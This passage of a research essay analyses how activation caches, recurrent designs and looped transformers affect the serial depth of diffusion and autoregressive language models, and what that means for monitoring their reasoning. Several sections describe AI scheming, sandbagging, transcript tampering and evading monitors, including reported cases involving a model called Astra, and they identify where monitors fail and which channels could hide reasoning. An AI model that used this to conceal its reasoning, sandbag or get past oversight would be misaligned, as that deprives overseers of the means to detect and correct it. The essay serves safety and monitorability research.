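The original LLaDA reuses nothing between denoising steps, which keeps it within the cap but makes it slow. Writing 1,024 tokens in 1,024 steps requires running the whole prompt and canvas through the network 1,024 times, although most of the activations barely change from one step to the next. Developers save time by storing some of them and reusing them in later steps. Stored activations are vectors, so they could in principle carry computation between steps outside the canvas, as self-conditioning does. Whether they do depends mainly on which layer computed each vector and which layer uses it.

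Most caching methods store an attention layer's keys and values. The layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from each position's activations. It compares a position's query with the keys of every position it may use, then sums those positions' values, giving closer matches more weight. In an autoregressive model, a position may use only itself and earlier positions, so adding a token at the end leaves all the earlier keys and values unchanged. The software keeps them in a key-value cache and runs the network on only the new token.

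### Exact caches

An exact cache holds the same numbers a fresh pass over the same tokens would produce. The autoregressive cache is exact, and so is DiffusionGemma's stored prompt, because the prompt's activations don't depend on the canvas. A finished block of text can also be cached exactly if it never attends to later blocks. *dKV-Cache* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that diffusion models built this way need training that takes the cache into account, which doubles the forward computation.

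Exact caches don't change the cap, because serial depth depends on the function, not on when the computer does the work. Suppose layer 20 uses stored keys from the prompt. Without the cache, the network would compute those keys in its first 19 layers while the canvas passed through the same layers, so the longest path into layer 20 would be no longer. Sheffield and colleagues write that it would be "wholly unreasonable" to call a model deep only because it uses caching. Their definition also ignores small rounding differences, which matters because a cached run and a fresh run rarely match to the last bit.

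### Approximate caches in masked diffusion models

In LLaDA, attention runs in both directions, so a new token anywhere on the canvas changes the keys and values everywhere, including in the prompt. This makes a cache from an earlier step out of date. Several methods reuse it anyway, because the keys and values change so little between neighbouring steps. These methods work on trained models without further training.

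*Fast-dLLM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the answer into blocks, usually of 32 tokens, and fills them from left to right. Before starting a block, the network runs over the whole text once and stores the keys and values of the prompt and the finished blocks. During the block's denoising steps, it recomputes only the block and the masked positions after it. A variant called DualCache also stores the keys and values of those later positions, so each step recomputes only the current block. Once the block is full, the network recomputes everything. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, caching raised LLaDA's speed from 6.7 to 21.2 tokens per second, and accuracy went from 79.3% to 79.5%. On an instruction-following test, accuracy fell from 57.1% to 53.6%.

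Ma and colleagues cache without dividing the text into blocks. Their main method stores a token's keys and values one step after the sampler commits it, and recomputes every position that is still masked. Every few steps (eight for LLaDA), it discards the cache and recomputes everything. The delay is needed because the network still has a mask at a position during the pass that leads the sampler to commit a token there, so the vectors from that pass describe a mask. Without the delay, accuracy fell almost to zero when the cache covered most of the text. A faster variant caches the prompt once and never refreshes it. Another recomputes little more than the two newest tokens and a few neighbours, and its output quality drops unless it refreshes the cache every second step.

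*dLLM-Cache* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) stores more per layer: the keys, the values, and the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts. It refreshes the prompt's vectors less often than the answer's, for example every 100 steps and every 10. Between refreshes, each layer computes a new value vector for every position in the answer, compares it with the stored one, and fully updates only the quarter of positions that changed most. On GSM8K, this made the LLaDA base model about three times as fast, and accuracy was 70.7%, compared with 69.1% without caching.

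In all three methods, the network's output at each step depends on vectors it computed from an older canvas. Information therefore passes between steps outside the tokens, so the derivation of the cap no longer applies as it stands.

### Why old activations need not add depth

These methods exist to save time, and the argument that follows is an inference from their design, not a published result. Write h(k, t) for the output of layer k in step t. A layer works on the output of the layer below, and the keys and values it uses also come from the output of the layer below, either in the current step or in an earlier one:

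h(k, t) = layer k applied to h(k − 1, t) and to h(k − 1, earlier steps)

Let D(k) be the length of the longest path from a token on any canvas to any output of layer k, in any step. If one layer takes c gates, then

D(k) ≤ D(k − 1) + c

and for a network with L layers, D(L) ≤ L × c. The number of steps has dropped out. For LLaDA, the bound stays at the earlier estimate of about 2,400.

A path can still cross several steps. For example, it could go through layers 1 to 10 in step 5, enter the cache as a layer 11 key, continue through layers 11 to 20 in step 6, and finish with layers 21 to 32 in step 7. That is 32 layers in total, the same number as in a single pass, because a path can move to a later step but never back to a lower layer.

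In the twelve-stage calculation from earlier, the network can complete three stages per pass. The first result, r₁, is ready about a third of the way up the layers, r₂ two thirds of the way up, and r₃ at the top. A cache could pass r₂ to the next step, but only to the layers in the top third, which have room for one more stage, so the next pass would also end with r₃. No layer can read r₃ from the cache and continue from there, so the model still has to write r₃ on the canvas to reach stage 4.

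### Recurrent networks and the Mamba comparison

Preventing paths from moving down through the layers isn't enough to limit depth to the number of layers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse networks with recurrent blocks, in which a layer's state at one token feeds into the same layer's state at the next. Paths in these networks only go up through the layers or sideways along the text, yet the bound on depth grows with L + T, where L is the number of layers and T is the number of tokens. A 32-layer network reading 1,024 tokens could have a path of 1,056 moves, because each sideways move adds computation while staying in the same layer. With an attention cache, a sideways move that adds computation also goes up a layer, so a path through 32 layers can have at most 32 such moves.

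Some recurrent designs are much shallower than they look. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, also passes a hidden state from token to token, but Sheffield and colleagues count it as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer. The reason is that each update has a simple form:

new state = a × old state + b

The numbers a and b depend on the layer's input at that token but not on the old state. Two updates in a row therefore combine into a single update of the same form:

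a₂ × (a₁ × s + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁) × s + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

A circuit can combine 1,024 updates in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in 10 rounds instead of 1,024. An ordinary recurrent network applies a nonlinear function at every token, so its updates don't combine this way. DeltaNets, a related design used in the open model Kimi-K3, can also be computed in parallel, though the circuit is somewhat deeper. Sheffield and colleagues find the extra depth in Kimi-K3 somewhat concerning.

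A model's depth therefore depends on whether a shallow parallel calculation could give the same result, not on whether a developer runs the model one token at a time with hidden state passing along. This test also helps with one of the caches.

### Checking the argument against each method

Fast-dLLM is the simplest case. Within a block, the network stores nothing new, so a chain of computation can pass between denoising steps through the cache only once, from the pass that filled the cache to a later pass in the same block. The next full pass starts from the tokens again.

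With dKV-Cache, a path can move between tokens many times before the next refresh, because the vectors stored for one token may depend on vectors stored for another token in an earlier step, and so on. Each move goes up a layer, so the bound holds. The variant that never refreshes the prompt stores the prompt's vectors at the start of generation, when the canvas holds almost nothing but masks, so they can contain little besides what the prompt provides.

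dLLM-Cache needs more care because a layer can reuse its own earlier output. At each step, the layer keeps or replaces the old output for each position, and the result affects the next step's choice. Although each step depends on the last, the keep-or-replace operations can be combined in parallel, as in Mamba, because the final output is the most recent replacement. Finding that replacement among ten steps takes four rounds. The layer also has to compare value vectors and rank the positions by how much they changed. By a rough count under Redwood's rules, these operations together add about 30 gates of depth per layer, which would raise LLaDA's depth from 2,400 to about 3,400. Running more steps between refreshes would add very little.

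*d²Cache* (2025) breaks the rule, but only slightly. It also refreshes only some positions, and according to *BlockBatch* (2026), it picks the masked ones partly by the network's confidence in its predictions. Those predictions come from the top layer, so if the method uses them to decide which positions the next pass recomputes from the first layer up, information can pass from the top layer back to the bottom without crossing the canvas. The choice of positions can't carry much information. If the method refreshed 64 of 256 positions, the choice could carry about 200 bits, compared with millions in the cache. A developer could log the refreshed positions at every step, and a monitor could treat that list like the pattern of masks on the canvas. Without such a log, the strict bound on depth grows with the number of steps.

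### What an approximate cache still hides

The argument limits how long a hidden calculation can be, but not how much information the cache carries. If each of LLaDA's 32 attention heads keeps its own 128-number key and 128-number value, the cache stores 8,192 numbers per position in each layer, or 262,144 over 32 layers. At 16 bits per number, that is about 4.2 million bits, compared with about 17 bits for a token in LLaDA's vocabulary.

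Some of that information would otherwise disappear. In the earlier example with "Paris" and "Lyon", the upper layers may represent both cities at the masked position, and other positions may have attended to it before the cache stored their vectors. A guess that was never written to the canvas can then affect later steps. If the sampler can replace tokens, the cache could also preserve a token's influence after the sampler has overwritten it. The three groups tested their caches on LLaDA and Dream, whose usual samplers don't replace committed tokens, so this problem would arise only if a cache were combined with a sampler that does.

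Approximate caches also complicate the earlier test of changing a digit in a saved canvas and rerunning the remaining steps, because those steps now depend on the cache as well as the canvas. An investigator would have to either save the cache or replay the run, with the same refresh schedule, from a step that recomputed everything. For Fast-dLLM, the replay would start at the beginning of the block. For dLLM-Cache, it might have to start 100 steps back, because the prompt's vectors can be that old.

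The evidence on how much the models use this channel is mixed. Wu and colleagues measured how similar LLaDA's keys and values are at different steps, on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Neighbouring steps scored close to 1, and distant steps scored as low as about 0.85. The high similarity between neighbouring steps suggests that the cache mostly repeats what a fresh pass would compute. But a cache can change the results noticeably. With dKV-Cache, LLaDA solved 76 of HumanEval's 164 coding problems instead of 65, while its GPQA accuracy fell from 30.8% to 28.1%. The survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that caching usually lowers quality, though only slightly when the cache refreshes every two to eight steps.

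None of these scores shows that the models hide anything in the cache. There is good reason to doubt that they do, because training never included an out-of-date cache and so gave the network no incentive to leave useful information there. Reinforcement learning on answers generated with the cache switched on would create that incentive, and the network could then learn to store information for later steps. The depth limit would still hold, but a monitor would miss more of the reasoning within it.

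### Caches that let early layers read late ones

The argument fails if a lower layer can read something that a higher layer wrote. Designers might allow this to save memory. *Stochastic KV Routing* (Filippova, Grangier and colleagues, 2026), for example, proposes letting the layers of ordinary transformers share caches, because keeping a full one for every layer takes a lot of memory. If upper layers read vectors from lower ones, a path still only goes up, but sharing in the other direction would let it come back down and go through the layers again.

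Looped transformers make this easy to do by accident. MBaert (2026), in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an example from the paper on Huginn, a looped model. Suppose the model runs its block ten times per token but has memory for only five sets of keys and values. Loop 6 then overwrites the set from loop 1, loop 7 overwrites the set from loop 2, and so on. When the model starts on the next token, loop 1 attends to vectors that loop 6 wrote for the previous token. A path can now run like this:

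token 1, loop 6 → token 2, loop 1 → token 2, loop 6 → token 3, loop 1 → …

Each new token adds five loops to the longest path, so after n tokens it is 10 + 5 × (n − 1) loops long. At 1,000 tokens, that is 5,005 loops, compared with 10 if every loop had its own set of cached activations. The tokens provide room for the calculation but don't have to describe it, and MBaert notes that they could be arbitrary filler. The Huginn paper, which MBaert quotes, describes the same effect as a computation "deeper than the current number of recurrence steps".

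Sheffield and colleagues draw the same distinction. They count an ordinary looped transformer that repeats its whole forward pass k times as k times as deep, but say that the depth of the version with a shared cache grows linearly with the number of tokens. The depth of a looped diffusion model could similarly grow with the number of denoising steps if it reused its cache between them. In the earlier example, a model of LLaDA's size that ran all its layers four times per step had a depth of 9,600. If its four loops shared two sets of keys and values, each later step could add two loops, or 4,800 gates. After 128 steps the bound would be about 619,000.

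MBaert wrote the post in response to public debate about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship autoregressive model, which press reports suggested might use loops. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of Astra's computation graph is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. MBaert objects that Pachocki could have meant the depth per token or over a whole answer. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* takes a calmer view, arguing that a 32-layer model run twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model run once. That is true if each run reads only vectors from the same run at earlier tokens, but not if the first run can also read the second run's vectors from earlier tokens.

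To test Astra from the outside, MBaert gave several models long chains of small calculations and told them to reply with only the final number. At a 50% success rate, Astra could handle chains about four times as long as the next best OpenAI model. MBaert then found that Astra could sometimes predict the result without doing every step, and switched to operations that made this harder. All the models did worse, but Astra still led by a factor of about three. The lead could come from a shared cache, more loops or better training, so the test is weak evidence about Astra's architecture. But it suggests that a statement about depth per token is a poor guide to how much unwritten reasoning a model can do.

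### What to ask about a deployed system

Developers can test whether a fresh pass over the current tokens gives the same output as the cached run. They can switch the cache off, use the same random seed and compare the predictions at every step. Comparing benchmark scores isn't enough, because different computations can get the same score. If the predictions match apart from rounding, the cache adds no depth, whatever its design. If they differ, whether the cache adds depth depends on which layer writes each stored vector and which layer reads it.

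The same questions apply to caches passed between models. In its *proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability*, Redwood Research asks companies to disclose whether their AI agents receive parts of one another's key-value caches. If the agents run the same network and each layer reads only what the same layer wrote, sharing caches adds no serial depth, by the argument above. It would still let agents exchange large amounts of information that no person can read.

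In the table, k stands for any layer, and a slot is the memory for one set of keys and values.

| Design | Which layer writes? | Which layer reads? | Same output from a fresh pass over the current tokens? | Longest opaque path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact cache of a prompt or finished block | k | k | Yes | One pass |
| Fast-dLLM and dKV-Cache | k, from an older canvas | k | No | One pass |
| dLLM-Cache | k, from an older canvas | k | No | One pass, plus the work of choosing positions |
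| d²Cache | k, but top-layer confidence helps choose the positions | k | No | One pass if the list of refreshed positions counts as readable, otherwise grows with each step |
| Mamba | k, from the previous token | k | Yes | One pass, plus a few rounds per layer |
| Looped model with a slot for each loop | k in loop r | k in loop r | Yes | All the loops for one token |
| Looped model with shared slots | k in a late loop | k in an early loop | No | Grows with each token or step |

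## Whether one forward pass is enough for hidden scheming

A token-only diffusion model can do a lot of unwritten work in parallel, but it can build one unwritten result on another only within a single forward pass. Safety researchers hope such limits make scheming hard to hide. A model schemes when it strategically pretends to be aligned to gain or keep power for its own ends. For example, it might behave well in tests because it expects more freedom afterward.

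The limit supports the claim that the model can't plan at length unseen. People sometimes infer that it can't scheme unseen either, which follows only if scheming requires long planning. That assumption is the weakest part of the argument.

### Why hard tasks should leave a written trace

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard version of the argument, which is about autoregressive models. Its 41 authors include many from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

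1. The most severe harms, such as a model copying its own weights out of its developer's control without anyone noticing, take sophisticated planning.
2. Planning needs working memory, a place to put intermediate results and use them again. In a transformer, a long enough chain of steps has to use the chain of thought for this, because nothing else takes information from late layers back to early ones.
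3. Models learn in pre-training to use words much as people do, so people can usually understand what they write.
4. A monitor that reads the chain of thought can therefore catch the plan.

For a token-only diffusion model, the second step of the argument follows from the earlier derivation, with the canvas in place of the chain of thought. The third step depends on the canvases staying readable.

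Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model that writes its reasoning down because it can't finish the task otherwise and one that just tends to. Models caught cheating on a task have written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning, but nobody knows how often they needed to write them down. A tendency could disappear if a model learned that someone was monitoring it, or if training rewarded shorter reasoning. A need is harder to train away, so safety researchers are interested in limits on serial depth.

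In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) adapted earlier experiments in which models had misbehaved without admitting it in their reasoning. When the misbehaviour was made harder to carry out, the models had to use their chain of thought to work out how to do it, and a monitor could see it. The researchers also tried to get models past the monitor on purpose. The models could learn to obscure their intentions, but only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated optimisation against the monitor.

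This is good evidence for the link between difficulty and visibility, but much weaker evidence about which harmful acts are difficult, because the experimenters set the difficulty themselves. Korbak and colleagues think that self-exfiltration and sabotage probably do take hard reasoning, but they expect more exceptions as people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks. For example, a model that approves payments can do damage by approving the wrong one.

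The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the large AI developers, takes a similar view in a brief also called *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. It says monitoring works best against harms that need complex reasoning and will miss those that don't. It advises preferring architectures that need written reasoning for serial work, at least until other ways of examining a model's internals give similar insight.

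### Whether a schemer has to think it through each time

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) analyzes whether training could produce schemers, which he defines as models that understand how developers train them and perform well in training specifically to gain power for themselves or other AIs later. A schemer needs to do extra reasoning that an honest model doesn't, about its goals and when to act on them. Training might select against schemers because of this extra reasoning.

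The extra reasoning could take little compute, though. A model with memory could make the decision once and then act on it, just as someone who plans to quit after their bonus arrives doesn't go over the reasons every morning. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the extra reasoning takes 0.1% of the model's compute.

That share measures how much computation scheming takes, but the limit on token-only models is on how long a chain of unwritten reasoning can be. In LLaDA, 0.1% of a forward pass over 1,024 positions is about 7 billion multiplications, which is plenty for a check that the network can do in parallel. Checking whether a prompt looks like a test is probably one of these, since the network can compare many features of the prompt at once with what it has learned about tests. A long plan might need no more computation than this and still not fit in one forward pass, because each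 stage depends on the result of the previous one.

The model could also have done the long reasoning earlier, during training. Sheffield and colleagues exclude training from their measure of depth. Otherwise every model would count as extremely deep, because training repeatedly passes information from a network's output back to its earlier layers. This is sensible for comparing architectures, but it means that a model with a low measured depth may still have weights that took a lot of serial computation to produce. If training left a model with the habit of behaving well unless the situation looks like a real opportunity to misbehave, the model only has to recognise the situation to follow the habit.

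Another model could also have done the reasoning. Developers often train a model on another model's output, a practice called distillation. Sheffield and colleagues warn that a low-depth model might pick up abilities this way that it couldn't have learned on its own, and they are especially worried about it learning to hide messages in its chain of thought. So a token-only diffusion model trained on the output of a deep recurrent model deserves more suspicion than its own depth alone would justify.

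Redwood's researchers think serial reasoning matters more than this. They list worrying tasks that seem to need a lot of it, including starting a rogue internal deployment (running copies of a model inside the company without permission), plotting to disempower humanity, and performing well in training to gain power later. They argue that a model can consider many strategies in parallel, but at some point it may have to develop and revise one of them.

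That argument is persuasive for a rogue deployment, where the model has to get past particular security measures in a particular order. It is much less persuasive for performing well in training, because a schemer that wants to look aligned just does the task as an honest model would. Its only extra work is to keep checking whether it is time to stop.

Redwood's position still has some merit. A habit learned in some situations may fail in new ones. If a developer changes the monitoring system, moves the model to different hardware or plants a fake opportunity, a schemer relying only on habit may react badly, and adapting would require it to think. A developer can therefore make hidden scheming harder by changing the conditions often, even though the pretence itself takes almost no computation.

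Some harmful acts also need little planning, such as deliberately underperforming on a test (sandbagging), leaving a flaw out of a code review, or recommending the worse of two security designs. One forward pass may be enough for a model to choose the worse design without writing down why.

### How much fits in one pass

Any safety argument that relies on monitoring therefore needs a measurement of what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) explicitly requires a safety case of this kind to establish that the model can't cause a catastrophe through single forward passes alone.

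Researchers often test unwritten reasoning with two-hop questions, which require combining two facts. To name the capital of the country where the composer Sibelius was born, a model has to recall Finland and then Helsinki. If it must answer at once, it has to do both steps inside the network. A correct answer doesn't prove that it did, because the model may have seen the whole question before or may associate Sibelius with Helsinki directly.

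*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts that no earlier text could have contained. Without written reasoning, the models couldn't combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. So models can do two-step reasoning without writing it down, but how well they do it depends on how they learned the facts.

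Newer models are better at unwritten multi-hop reasoning about real facts. For *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt designed questions to avoid lucky shortcuts. GPT-4, from 2023, answered about 10% of the two-hop questions and 4% of the three-hop ones, while Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, answered 60% and 34%. Every model he tried was at or near chance on four hops.

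Three hops is very short for a plan, but a piece of scheming can be about that long. For example, a model might reason that it seems to be in a test, that models that fail tests get retrained, and that it should therefore behave. The comparison may not be fair, because recalling three facts in a row may be easier or harder than drawing three inferences. A model that has read a lot about AI deception may also know the whole sequence as a single fact.

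*Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of test beyond recall by estimating time horizons for leading models working without a chain of thought. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes at a fixed success rate, usually 50%. Greenblatt had earlier estimated time horizons for maths problems, also without a chain of thought, and found 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a doubling about every nine months. He used Claude's estimates of the human times, so the trend is more trustworthy than the 3.5-minute figure.

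Sheffield and colleagues think such measurements are well worth making but see two problems with relying on them. A model told to answer immediately may not try very hard, so the score can be too low. If researchers train it heavily on the test format to correct this, it may learn new abilities, so the score can be too high. They also mention that the model could sandbag. The models that most need testing are the ones with a reason to deliberately do badly, and sandbagging may take little reasoning.

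A matching test for a token-only diffusion model would use a canvas with room only for the answer and a single denoising step. LLaDA scored 65.5% on MMLU in much the same set-up, but MMLU mostly tests recall. Running Greenblatt's questions this way would show how many hops LLaDA can do in one pass, and adding denoising steps with a larger canvas would show how much it gains from writing.

### Depth grows slowly, and ability grows faster

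In ordinary models, serial depth has changed slowly. Among open models that write their reasoning in text, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a serial depth above 17,000 by their count, and they would be surprised if any closed model of that kind had more than twice that.

They estimate that model depth grows about 22% a year, which doubles it in about three and a half years. Among open models, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of active parameters, meaning those the network uses on a given token. Under a standard rule for efficient training, active parameters should grow as the square root of training compute, so depth grows as the eighth root of compute. Leading developers have increased training compute about fivefold a year, and the eighth root of 5 is 1.22. The estimate assumes that past trends continue, and developers might find it efficient to add depth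 somewhat faster, but because of the eighth root, even a large error in compute growth would change the growth rate of depth only slightly.

Models' ability without written reasoning has grown much faster than their depth. In Greenblatt's maths estimate, it doubled four or five times in the period in which depth, on Redwood's trend, would double once. The two aren't directly comparable, because ability is measured by how long a problem takes a person, and a problem that takes twice as long need not have twice as many serial steps. Even so, extra depth can't plausibly explain most of the gain. Models must be storing more ready-made results, doing more in parallel, or using their layers more efficiently.

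This matters for token-only models because the cap limits the number of gates, and a model can learn to use fewer gates for each step of reasoning. If one hop of recall needs four of LLaDA's 32 layers, the network has room for eight hops, and a model that currently manages three could more than double that without adding layers. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that as models do more complex reasoning in their activations, fewer tasks will force them to write it out. The cap must eventually stop this kind of improvement, at least on problems with no parallel shortcut, but nobody knows how far today's models are from that point.

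### What OpenAI and the press have said about GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the most prominent case of a model whose reasoning became harder to monitor. Public discussion of it has mixed OpenAI's statements with reports about its design.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could sandbag evaluations without detection and sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in innocent-looking text, and concludes that the risk "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks".

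The system card, a longer safety document, uses stronger language, describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, with lower scores than Sol at most output lengths, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. A few days later, chief scientist Pachocki published the essay *An Alien Mind* (2026). *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong commentary, quotes him as writing there that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing", and reports that he still treats monitoring as OpenAI's main bet.

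The technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, another name for looping, in part of Astra. Jeremy Kahn (2026) wrote in Fortune that, in the argument that followed, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of loops to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki also said that monitoring could get harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". The safety overview doesn't mention loops, and OpenAI has promised more details of the architecture later.

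OpenAI has therefore confirmed the drop in monitorability but hasn't blamed the architecture for it. Sheffield and colleagues call the cause unclear, though they think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it. Pachocki has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but that doesn't rule out this explanation. OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been slightly shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. On Redwood's trend, that would be about three and a half to five and a half years of growth in depth in one release.

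Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, asked Pachocki to lead the development of an industry standard on monitorability with thoughtful technical specifications. Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki, had already recommended that developers decide deliberately whether to adopt an architecture without monitorable reasoning, and record the decision in the system card.

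The results on Astra fit the distinction between planning and scheming fairly well. Astra could sandbag undetected, which is a simple act, but OpenAI has no sign yet that it can hide the reasoning for hard tasks. These results are evidence only of what Astra can do when told to. In ordinary use, OpenAI reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. Failing to find hidden reasoning in text is fairly weak evidence that there is none, because a monitor can't distinguish well-hidden reasoning from its absence.

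### What a token-only diffusion model would give a monitor

We can put numbers on this distinction by returning to calculations made of stages. One piece of unwritten work is a check with three stages, such as deciding whether this is a test and how to act if it is. Another is a plan with 40 stages, such as a route past a company's security. Neither has a parallel shortcut. As before, we assume that the network completes three stages in one pass, and that extra depth is as useful as the depth it already has. The table gives the fewest intermediate results that the model has to write.

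| Model | Depth, in forward passes | Equivalent growth at 1.22 times a year | Results written for the check | Results written for the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-only | 1 | None | 0 | 13 |
| Token-only, with a network twice as deep | 2 | 3.4 years | 0 | 6 |
| 12 steps joined by unreadable vectors | 12 | 12 years | 0 | 1 |
| 48 steps joined by unreadable vectors | 48 | 19 years | 0 | 0 |

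In every row, a model can make the check without writing down any intermediate results, so none of the depth limits discussed here would prevent it. How much of the plan it can hide depends on what passes between denoising steps. A token-only model has to leave 13 intermediate results on its canvases, and even a network twice as deep has to leave six. With 12 steps joined by opaque vectors, the model writes only one, which could be as bland as a date.

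Google DeepMind's method for counting depth gives a smaller multiple for DiffusionGemma at 12 steps. If its vectors are unreadable, its depth is 7.6 times Gemma's, which still equals about ten years of growth. Scaling takes a developer years and a lot of money, while adding a dense channel is one design decision, so a developer who wants to keep long plans visible should worry more about what passes between denoising steps than about how many layers the next model has. There is evidence that DiffusionGemma's vectors mostly look like ordinary words, and the jump would be less alarming if this also held for larger models.

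The 13 results help a monitor only if it receives the whole trajectory, because a sampler that replaces tokens could remove them from the finished text. A monitor that receives only the finished text would be like one that reads only a model's outputs. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, so access to the whole trajectory is likely to make a large difference.

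Ordinary models may overwrite a digit for innocent reasons, but a scheming model would have a motive to remove evidence of its reasoning. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Sheffield and colleagues mention that models involved were motivated to tamper with their transcripts. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that the models' chains of thought were one of the few ways to work out what had happened. A developer running a diffusion model should therefore have the sampling software save each canvas as it appears, somewhere the model can't reach.

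A saved trajectory may not contain anything useful. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two easily computed scores for written reasoning, which another language model can assign. Legibility measures whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage measures whether the text includes the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The fragments on early canvases would probably score lower on legibility than the final text. A trajectory should have better coverage than the final text whenever the sampler replaces tokens, which would be easy to check by scoring both.

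Training could also make the canvases less revealing than a chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues point out that reasoning models are usually rewarded only for their final answers, so their reasoning can contain things the answers are trained not to show, including an intent to misbehave. On a diffusion model's canvas, the reasoning and the answer may share the same positions, and a token that is part of the reasoning at step 5 may be part of the answer at step 12. If developers train the finished text to look good to people, some of that training pressure will also affect the reasoning. Reserving a separate block of the canvas for reasoning, and keeping it out of any reward for appearance, would reduce the problem but not remove it, because the same weights produce both blocks.

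A developer can have another model paraphrase the written reasoning at frequent intervals, which destroys messages hidden in the choice of words while keeping the meaning. Sheffield and colleagues expect this to take a lot of computation in autoregressive models because new wording makes the key-value cache useless. The original LLaDA has no such cache, so paraphrasing would add less computation. The paraphraser itself would still need some, and it would have trouble with a half-empty canvas, so it might have to wait until a whole block of reasoning was complete. By then the model could have finished a hidden calculation inside the block and stated the result in plain words, which a paraphrase would preserve.

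None of this helps against the three-stage check. A model that deliberately gives slightly worse advice in one situation may leave nothing in its trajectory except the advice. To catch that, a developer has to examine the behaviour itself, for instance by asking an independent model the same question or by comparing how the model behaves in situations that look like tests with how it behaves in situations that don't.
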